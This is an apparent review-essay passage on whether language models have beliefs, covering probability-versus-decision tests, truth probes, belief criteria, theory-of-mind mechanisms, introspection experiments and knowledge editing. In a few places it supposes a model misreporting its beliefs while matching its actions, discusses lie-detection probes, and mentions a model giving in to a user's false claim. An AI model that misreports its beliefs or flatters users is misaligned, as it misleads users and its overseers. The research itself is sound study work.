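| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 |

Yamin and colleagues' conclusion that the gaps are small for the strongest models is fair for three of the tasks. In the heart disease task, however, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning left more out of their reports than Llama did.

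On the other test, choices moved reliably in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, they did not clearly move in the wrong direction, but may not have moved reliably in the right one. Only Llama on fever violated the condition.

The researchers also checked whether the reports followed the rules of probability. For example, the probability a model gives that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities it gives for each age group, weighted by how likely it rates the patient to be in that group. The models often broke this rule, including models that did well on the other tests. A model can still act on the beliefs it reports when they are inconsistent with each other, as many people do.

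A model could fail the first test even if a single degree of belief produced both its report and its diagnosis. If each reflects that belief slightly unreliably, the diagnosis adds information to the report, just as reading a second, slightly unreliable thermometer in the same room improves an estimate of the temperature.

### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Wilder (September 2026), treats a model's belief as a hidden number. Smolin and Wilder infer this number from many answers, rather than taking any one answer as the belief, and test how well it predicts the rest of the answers.

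The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it reads about a social-science experiment and predicts which of two groups scored higher. The researchers asked 16 separate questions about each case. Three were about how likely the event was, and one of these asked for a number. The other thirteen asked for decisions, most of which came in three equivalent forms. For kidney disease, the model was told to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%, asked whether to screen given that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that wins 4 points or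 loses 1. By the rule for bets, the threshold is 20% in all three forms.

The hidden number, *z*, lies between 0 and 1. The researchers assumed that the model's stated probability would average out at *z*, and that its chance of saying yes to a decision would follow

log-odds(yes) = α + β × log-odds(z)

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). They required β to be above zero, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction of this kind, a single number could encode any behaviour at all, and fitting the answers would mean nothing. They estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases. In new cases they inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the others.

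When a model answered the same question differently for two patients, the inferred numbers were used to predict which patient got the higher answer. For the most capable of the nine models, these predictions were right 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were of the model's own answers, so a model could score well while being wrong about who had kidney disease.

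Weaker models were much less predictable. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two forms of the decision and tested it on the third, or fitted it on two domains and tested it on another. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

They also tested how well a model's stated probability alone predicted its choices. For the best models, it gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that all the other answers gave together. This is the best evidence so far that a model's "60%" is connected to its choices and isn't just a stock phrase. For weaker models, the stated probability was a noticeably poorer substitute for the other answers.

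The three forms of the decision also show whether a model's numbers can be taken literally. The researchers used α and β to calculate the value of *z* at which a model was equally likely to say yes or no, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show in detail, came close to the instructed threshold in all three forms. Qwen3 32B and especially Gemma 3 4B did not, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another form, which may reflect caution.

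So a weaker model that says 60% but refuses odds of 2 to 1 may still have something like a degree of belief. It may rank patients in a similar order whether it is betting, screening or estimating, even if the 60% it reports doesn't correspond to a probability of 60%. That would reconcile some of these results with the failures that Pal and colleagues found, since their test depended on whether a model's number was above or below the market's. The two studies also tested different models, and the most consistent ones here are newer.

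### The same patient, reasoned about twice

A model's written reasoning differs from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters in two models of different strength, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For 30 cases in each domain, they had each model reason about the case five times without naming a probability, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning.

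Differences in the reasoning a model was given accounted for about half of the variation in its answers about the same case. If a model says 30% in one conversation and 55% in another, it may have formed a different view of the same patient in each. Answers also predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, though they still did so fairly well when the reasoning differed.

This bears on which entity would have the belief. Much of the estimate seems to belong to the model across conversations, while some of it exists only in a single conversation. This also complicates every experiment in which the model gives the probability in one conversation and makes the decision in another, including the medical tests. If the two don't match, the model may have reasoned to a different conclusion in each conversation and acted on both.

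### What a risk calculator would score

A short program could add up points for a patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes, turn the total into a probability of kidney disease, and recommend screening if the probability exceeds a threshold. One hidden number would predict its answers perfectly. The program would also pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests, because its decisions depend only on the probability it reports. Yet few people would say that it believes the patient is ill.

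Whether this matters depends on what a degree of belief is. Keeling and Street distinguish two traditions. Many economists treat degrees of belief as a convenient summary of choices. If a person's choices are consistent enough, a set of probabilities and values describes them, and there is no further question about what is in the person's head. In the other tradition, degrees of belief are real mental states that help cause choices. On the economists' view, the calculator has a very limited kind of degree of belief, and the strongest language models have many degrees of belief. On the other view, good predictions are evidence of a belief only if something that works like a belief best explains them, and we already have a better explanation of the calculator's predictions.

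The most important difference between the calculator and a language model is that the calculator works only on a narrow task. It can't judge a Werewolf player, and somebody had to write its threshold rule. The best models applied rules they had only just read to three unrelated kinds of case. An interpretationist, who judges belief by successful prediction, should find this fairly persuasive. But all 16 questions about a patient asked for one quick judgement of the same event. Someone who believes that a patient is probably ill will also ask different follow-up questions, word a letter more carefully and be surprised by a negative test result. Smolin and Wilder leave multi-step decisions to future work.

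Successfully predicting a model's actions from its reported beliefs can't establish that the reports are sincere either. Yamin and colleagues describe passing their tests as "closer to failing to falsify" a report than to proving it, because a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and choose its actions to match. Failing the tests is more informative, but only about the report. If a model's bets contradict its stated probability of 60%, it wasn't acting on that probability when it made them, but it may have been acting on a different one.

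People would not pass all these tests. In the satirical blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica imagines a speaker whose audience objects to the word "beliefs" and then to each replacement for it. The speaker protests that the beliefs people report also change depending on how they are asked, and don't always explain people's decisions. This is a good reason not to demand perfect consistency from a model, but it doesn't show that a model's inconsistencies have the same causes as a person's.

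### Beliefs and moves on a grid

When a model acts badly, it may have a mistaken belief or may have failed to act on a correct one. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tried to measure these two failures separately. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move one step at a time through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

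They measured regret, the shortfall from the best possible result that Riemer and colleagues used for rock-paper-scissors, and split it into two parts:

regret = belief-action gap + value of missing information

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in a cell where going left earns 1 point and going right earns nothing, and a 40% chance that it is in a cell where the values are reversed. If it knew which cell it was in, it could always earn 1 point. Without knowing, its best move is left, which earns 0.6 on average. If it goes right instead, it earns 0.4 on average, so its regret is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Of this, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 is the value of the missing information. The other 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 is the belief-action gap, the amount it lost by not making the best move given its belief.

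To apply this to a language model, the researchers needed its beliefs and its values. They estimated the beliefs with probes. They inferred the values from the moves the model made. Over 3,194 decisions, they compared moves the model made at once with moves it made after reasoning:

| Average per decision | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
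| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

These figures suggest that reasoning brought the model's moves much closer to its beliefs while making the beliefs less certain, but both estimates behind them are weak. The value model correctly predicted only 29.2% of moves in new positions before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four directions would give 25%. The researchers fitted a separate value model to each condition, so the gap between moves and beliefs could have shrunk partly because the second value model described the moves better. The two may also measure value on different scales, which would make it risky to compare 0.467 directly with 0.268.

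The probes found the model's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, although before reasoning they were nearly always within one cell. The model's prompt showed the whole maze and its own position at every step, so the rise in "missing information" from 0.214 to 0.314 may only mean that the location became harder for the probe to read. The direction of the main result is more certain than its size, since the gap also shrank from 0.514 to 0.288 in decisions where every probe was right.

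Some of the other findings don't depend on probes or inferred values. In three decisions where the model walked into a wall, the researchers asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, and it correctly said yes. Three cases are only an illustration, and the model may not have used this information when it moved. But the same pattern appears in a larger sample, in which Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to see which move it favoured and what it would say about the cells around it. The model changed its preferred move 682 times, and in only 14 of these did any of its answers about the maze change from wrong to right or the reverse.

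The model's written reasoning mattered far more. When the researchers inserted a sentence asserting that its second choice was the correct move, the model usually switched to that move, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% likely to choose another. A neutral sentence changed its preference less than 10% of the time. A person might switch just as readily on the word of a trusted companion, but the text gave the model no sign that the inserted sentence wasn't its own reasoning.

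## What measurements inside models show about belief

Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where a model took itself to be in a maze. Most research on belief inside models uses probes to find out whether a model registers a statement as true. This approach is appealing because researchers can record and change every number a language model computes, while nobody can do the same with all the activity in a person's brain.

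### How a truth probe works

Researchers build and test a truth probe in four steps.

1. They collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Canberra is in Australia" and "Canberra is in France", and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the last token are the ones that can reflect the whole statement.
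3. They train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. It never receives the text.
4. They test it on new statements, preferably about other subjects.

The simplest classifier is linear. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where *h* is the list of activations for a statement, *μ* is their average over the training statements, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If we picture each statement as a point in space, *w* is a direction, and true statements lie further along it than false ones. Researchers call it a truth direction.

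The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe almost always rates the false statement higher.

Reading information from a model's activations with perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model uses that information, as Millière and Buckner warned. A radiologist can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to work out how old she is. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

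### "The earth doesn't orbit the sun"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell claimed in the title of an influential early paper, published in 2023, that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes, they trained small neural networks, called probes, on activations from two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, using about 6,000 statements on six topics, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and accuracy was high.

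Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to do without labels. Their method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The probe gives a probability *p*⁺ to "Canberra is in Australia" and *p*⁻ to "Canberra is not in Australia", and training reduces

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

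The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty between the two sentences. The loss is 1.45 if both sentences get 0.9 and 0.25 if both get 0.5, but only 0.0001 if one gets 0.99 and the other 0.01. The method often reached more than 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. That suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while answering that it was false.

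In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tried both methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind did well on the original statements, but five of the six tested on negated ones did worse than chance. Adding hundreds of negated sentences about companies to the training data didn't help much with negated sentences about science. The probes trained without labels were right 50 to 57% of the time. The lowest possible score for these probes is 50%, because swapping "true" and "false" leaves the loss unchanged and the researcher picks whichever labelling works better.

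Some of these probes had learned to detect the word "not". A probe that assigns 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every negated sentence has a loss of zero, even though it has learned nothing about truth. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations of the two groups separately to prevent this, but the rescaling failed in two of the three layers where Levinstein and Herrmann tried a nonlinear probe.

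Levinstein and Herrmann also objected that consistency can't distinguish what is true from what is commonly accepted, since a probe that detects common acceptance will also give opposite scores to a sentence and its negation. Better data might not solve this problem. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves mathematically that the method of Burns and colleagues doesn't single out knowledge, and reports experiments in which the method found other features. Labeling statements as true or false doesn't remove the difficulty, because researchers can confidently label only settled facts, which also appear in textbooks.

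### Why negation reversed the probes

Later work has mostly solved the problem with negation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that simple true and false statements separate along straight lines in activation space. Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained only on affirmative sentences fail. In their account, a statement's activations are roughly

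h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. True and false statements differ in the same way along the direction *t_G* whether the sentence is affirmative or negated, but the difference along *t_P* reverses when the sentence is negated.

A probe trained on affirmative sentences learns the sum of the two directions, *t_G* + *t_P*. If they are at right angles, it gives a negated statement a score proportional to

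τ (|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

When *t_P* is longer than *t_G*, the bracket is negative and the probe labels true negated statements false. Poulis and colleagues found this in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. By the middle of the model's 32 layers, *t_G* was longer, and the same kind of probe handled negation well.

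This can't fully explain the earlier failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from late layers. But training on both kinds of sentence now works reliably. *Social Priors* (2026) applied a direction learned from sentences about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations, to 200 other statements in 15 models related to Qwen3 32B. Scores ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. However, at a threshold that accepted 1% of false statements as true, the probe typically recognised only half of the true ones, so one reading is much weaker evidence about a single statement than the averages suggest.

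Probes still work less well on statements that require some reasoning. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." To judge this sentence, the model has to locate five cities and count those in Germany. Truth directions appeared later in the model for these sentences than for simple facts, and a direction learned from simple facts transferred poorly to them.

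It is also still unclear what else truth probes might detect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The paper does provide some evidence that they don't merely detect what people have believed. Among false statements, the direction separating the ones that people of a past era believed from the ones they didn't was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. If the probe merely detected what people have believed, the two directions should have been much closer.

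### Four criteria for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that researchers had been looking for truth without saying what would count as a belief. Their paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | A state that fails |
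|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It marks mostly true things as true, on questions the model should get right | It marks "Canberra is in Australia" as false about as often as true |
| Coherence | It treats rewordings, negations and combinations of statements consistently | It marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects | It separates true from false for numbers but not for the locations of cities |
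| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Researchers switch it from true to false and the model's answers stay the same |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They argue that anyone interpreting a stranger's language has to start by assuming that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once a method works on easy facts, researchers can use it to look for mistaken beliefs.

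Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to somebody going out in the rain. To test whether the model uses its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", researchers could shift the activations for that statement towards falsehood. If the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was relying on that representation. The test is usually harder to design, because how a belief affects a model's behaviour depends on the model's goal. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things.

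Uniformity is the least well justified of the four requirements. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require it partly for convenience, since a method that works for statements about cities but fails for statements about numbers is of little use to anyone checking a model. They grant that a model that tracked truth separately in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. Representationalists, who hold that a belief is an internal state with the right causal role, could accept many such states without requiring that a single probe find them all.

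Two years later, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes. They applied the probes to both the main stream of activations, which runs through all the layers, and the output of single attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, since probes trained on varied statements found directions that held across subjects. The results were most encouraging for single heads. They conclude that models can have propositional attitudes on undemanding theories that define a belief by what it does.

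The evidence that models use what the probe finds answers the most serious objection to earlier probes, though its strength depends on which behaviour changes. A shift that makes a model write "false" instead of "true" might affect only the choice of word. A shift that changed the recommendation from umbrella to newspaper would be harder to explain that way. The result on uniformity is weaker, because a probe trained on many subjects at once can be fitted to whatever direction suits them all. A direction learned from cities alone and then tested on numbers would have to work on a subject it was not fitted to.

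### Information that doesn't reach the answer

An internal state can meet the accuracy criterion but fail the use criterion. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk looked for such cases in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (August 2026), using arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the model's answer to an early step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or confusing minutes with hours, and let the model continue. They tested four small Qwen and Llama models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

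Probes distinguished altered from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. Without extended reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their answers. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the models mostly gave either the lowest or the highest, and their error rate was about the same at both. Anyone relying on what the models said would therefore have missed errors that the probes caught.

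The probes couldn't predict whether a model would recover from the wrong step or miss a problem it would otherwise have solved. Their AUROC for telling these cases apart was 0.47 to 0.53, about the same as guessing. The estimate is rough because the models solved only 23 to 31% of the unaltered problems in the standard mode, so there were few correct answers for an error to spoil.

"Knowing" may be too strong a word for what the probes detected. Most of the signal appeared after a single layer, by which point the model could have done very little arithmetic, so the probe may have responded partly to numbers that looked out of place. However, a probe trained on four kinds of error also detected the fifth, with scores above 0.91. Goel and colleagues claim only "decodability, not causation".

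Training can change whether a model uses the information it represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in all of them. Before the assistant training, several models still answered poorly, and the training fixed their answers. In the four models where Laubrock traced the change, it was mainly in how the tokens after the statement used that information, though changes to the statement's own representation also contributed.

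Training can also do the opposite. In tests of whether a person or an AI had written a German text, probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers often ranked them in the wrong order, and assistant training made the answers worse on average. So by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, a state could become or stop being belief-like while its content stayed nearly the same, and a probe applied only to that state would not detect the change.

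### Noor's milk

These probes all test for what the model itself might take to be true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) also tests for what a model attributes to someone else. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers added a sentence such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained one probe to detect whether it was true and another to detect whether Noor believed it.

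In Mistral 7B, many attention heads contained information about which milk was really in the pitcher. Most contained nothing useful about Noor's belief, but probes could read it from a group of heads in the middle layers with more than 80% accuracy. Noor believes the pitcher contains almond milk if she saw the swap and oat milk if she didn't, so neither the sentence about the milk nor the sentence about what she saw is enough to give the answer. A linear probe that received those two facts separately could get at most three of the four combinations right, so the model must already have combined them.

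The other set of probes detects what is true in the story. Zhu and colleagues describe this as the model's own belief, which overstates the result, because a reader can keep track of what is true in a story without believing that a character like Noor exists.

The researchers then shifted the activations in the direction that marks a sentence as believed by the character and false in reality. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. "Both" means that the model answered the true-belief and false-belief versions of the same story correctly.

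| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B, shifted | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 7B, shifted | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Shifting the activations in random directions had almost no effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the change. Mistral nearly doubled the share of stories on which it got both versions right, while DeepSeek mostly made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Shifting Mistral's activations along directions found with belief questions only also raised its accuracy at predicting actions based on false beliefs, from 30% to 40%. This is weak evidence that naming a character's belief and predicting what the character will do share some internal processing.

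*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) also found that editing activations could correct a model's wrong answers about mental states. But the representations were sensitive to the wording of the prompt, much as models' answers changed when the story about Sam's bag was altered.

### Carla's coffee

The experiments with Noor show that some activations matter, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama 3 70B and two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

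According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first marks each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are all "first", and Carla, the cup and coffee are all "second". At the word for each drink, the model also stores the marks of the matching character and container. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their marks to find the mark of the matching drink, then uses that mark to find the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback.

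The researchers tested this by copying activations from a second story into the model as it processed the original one. The second story had different drinks in a different order, and its correct answer was tea, which came first. When they copied the final token's activations from a layer after layer 56 of 80, the model answered "tea" to the original question. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer".

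Beer was the wrong answer to both questions, and only the proposed mechanism predicts it. At those layers, the final token carries a reference to the first drink in the story, but not yet the drink's name. The reference taken from the second story would have retrieved tea there, but in the original story it retrieves the first drink there, beer.

At another step, the model uses information about what a character has seen. In a story where Carla can't observe Bob, the correct answer about what she believes is in the bottle is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues took a story in which the character could see and copied the model's activations for the sentence about who can observe whom into the story about Carla. The model then named the drink, although in the text Carla still couldn't observe Bob. This shows that its answer depended on an internal record of who could see whom, and not just on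 which drink was most likely.

A model could score highly on false-belief stories by using any of many shortcuts, so correct answers alone don't show how it works. Here, researchers used an account of how the model works to predict specific wrong answers, then made the model give them. The account covers a narrow range, though. Each experiment used 80 cases, all of which the model had answered correctly, and the main stories explicitly state who can see whom. So the experiments can't show why a model fails when it has to infer that Sam can see the popcorn through clear plastic. Prakash and colleagues did find the same mechanism in the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters are mistaken and not just uninformed.

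Much of the mechanism isn't specific to minds, since linking the cup to the coffee would help with any question about the cup. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (2026) reports something similar in three smaller models, which seem to store a character's beliefs and the real facts in the same format and use a separate step to select which to read. If so, a model that gives the real state of the milk when asked what Noor believes may have her belief available but retrieve the wrong item. That would fit with how readily a single added instruction improved models' answers about users' false beliefs. Language models seem to have learned to keep a log like the one kept by the short program that records who was in the room when the chocolate moved. The experiments don't settle whether keeping such a log amounts to understanding belief.

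### Acceptance and belief

Friedman and Duede think this kind of research starts in the wrong place. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. She reasons from it, keeps her other statements consistent with it and acts on it in court, but she may not believe it and wouldn't rely on it outside court. A state that played this role in a model could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. Philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief by how each changes with circumstances. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings.

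Some philosophers hold that a person's beliefs are fragmented, so that different beliefs guide the person in different settings. A probe trained on a list of isolated statements would have trouble revealing such fragmentation in a model. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers first need to study how a model behaves across many realistic settings, and then examine its internals to explain the patterns they find.

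Herrmann and Levinstein make the best case for looking inside models to study belief. A model's bets are hard to interpret when nobody can pay it, and anything in a prompt may influence its answers. But researchers can read every activation, change one and leave the rest alone, and restart the model with no memory of the last attempt. They can therefore separate causes that they couldn't tell apart from behaviour alone. For example, if a model tells a user that Australia's capital is Sydney, they can find out whether it has lost the information about Canberra or still has it but is giving in to the user.

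Part of this reply is out of date. Models now carry out long tasks with real software, so researchers can observe much more behaviour than in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that models did no long-term planning and had little behaviour to observe. The advantage of controlled changes remains, but an experimenter has to decide which changes in behaviour would count as changes in belief, and Friedman and Duede are right that no probe can decide that. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the criterion of use already refers to behaviour. To distinguish acceptance from belief, researchers could raise the stakes in a task and check whether the state that guides the model's actions changes even though the evidence hasn't.

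### Can a model report its own state?

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that researchers can find out what a model believes by asking it, because the model needs only to produce a reasonable answer, which doesn't require consulting its own activations. Even accurate self-reports don't show that a model has consulted them. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) notes that models can predict their own behaviour to some extent, but might do so from general patterns they learned in training. For example, a model could say that it tends to be polite because its training text described chatbots that way.

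A better test puts a known state into the model and checks whether the model reports it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised such a test in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares it to targeted neurosurgery. The experimenter finds the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as bread, and adds it while the model processes a prompt. In the prompt, the experimenter tells the model that a researcher may have injected a thought, and asks whether it notices one and what the thought is about. The prompt contains no hint of bread, so a model that correctly reports a thought about bread must have been influenced by the injected activations.

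Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models have some awareness of their internal states, but that it is "highly unreliable". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were the most capable models in the study but have since been superseded, generally did best. VentureBeat reported a success rate of about 20% at detecting injected concepts. Lindsey told the outlet that the conditions were unusually hard because the models had never encountered such a task in training. If the injection was too strong, the concept took over the model's output. Some versions that had not gone through the usual safety training often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected. Models also added details about their experience that the researchers couldn't check and thought were probably made up.

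A model might name an injected concept correctly without having noticed the injection, because injecting activations for bread makes the word "bread" more likely. This wouldn't explain why a model first says it has noticed something and only then names the concept, unless the injection also makes it more likely to answer yes to any question. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the injection with unrelated questions whose answer is no. KDnuggets' *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* lists a stricter condition, that the model form a further representation of its own state and not just translate the state into words. Lindsey's study didn't try to establish that.

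Bread is also a concept rather than a belief, since it can't be true or false on its own. Researchers could run an equivalent test for belief by changing the state that links Australia to Canberra, then asking the model both what the capital is and what it believes the capital is. If both answers changed to Sydney, the model might have checked its own state to answer the second question, or it might have just answered the question about Australia again. People usually answer questions about their beliefs in this second way, for example by looking out of the window when asked whether they believe it is raining.

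## Whether facts implanted in a model become beliefs

Suppose researchers train a model to output the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia." The model will repeat the sentence when asked even if it has merely stored it. If it believes the sentence, it should also send the parliament's documents to Sydney, place the foreign embassies there, and be able to answer a user who objects.

A false fact is better than a true one for testing whether a model draws inferences from what it learns. Text that calls Canberra the capital of Australia also puts the parliament and the embassies there, so a model could learn each fact separately. Almost no text puts the embassies in Sydney. If a model starts putting them there after learning only the false claim that Sydney is the capital, it has probably inferred their location from that claim.

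### Prince's new sibling

Early methods edited one fact at a time. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Prince", "sibling" and "Tyka Nelson". Some found the weights that seemed to link the subject to the object and overwrote them.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked what else ought to change after such an edit. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling called Nicholas Carminowe. Three things should follow:

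1. Nicholas Carminowe has a sibling called Prince, because the relation works both ways.
2. The founder of Paisley Park Records has a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe, because Prince founded that company.
3. Prince Roger Nelson has a sibling called Nicholas Carminowe, because that is Prince's full name.

Some facts should also stay the same. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling, and his mother is still the same person.

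Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the fact itself but often failed to change what followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best. *SUIT* (2025) applied the same test to an older editing method, MEMIT, and two newer ones, using 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

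| What should hold after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas's sibling is Prince | 19 | 21 | 26 |
| The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | 26 | 48 | 50 |
| The siblings of Paisley Park's founder include Nicholas | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Nicholas | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 7 | 100 | 100 |
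| Prince's mother is unchanged | 22 | 60 | 50 |

Edits made with the newer methods do much less damage to neighbouring facts and carry over to other names for the same person, but they still carry over poorly to logical consequences. The scores of zero may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since the model has to recall who founded the company before it can use the edit.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes that these effects occur because facts stored in similar weights tend to change together, whether or not they are logically related. An edit can therefore strengthen a statement that contradicts the new fact, and it may not carry over to questions in another language. By contrast, a person who learned in English that Prince had another sibling would not need to learn it again to answer in French.

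### Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?

A model can also learn a fact from ordinary training without learning its simplest consequence. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When they gave it the description and asked for the name, it answered correctly 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first. If the sentences had put the name first, it never answered correctly, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name.

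Models answer such questions easily when the sentence is in the prompt, so the problem was not a failure to understand "is". The same pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Newer models store far more, but they still have trouble with reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each question *q*, they calculated

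g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counted as encoded if *g* was above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that reproduced the passage leading up to the fact. It counted as known only if *g* was above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they didn't reason first.

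The models had more trouble with reversed questions, but not when they could choose the answer from a list. Reasoning let them recover 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't produce directly. A model that fails to say which band first played at the Boardwalk club may therefore still have encoded that it was Oasis. This doesn't explain the result with the invented composer, where even the model's probabilities gave no sign that it had learned the reversed fact. Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere in the reverse order, so the newer models may have learned both directions from text.

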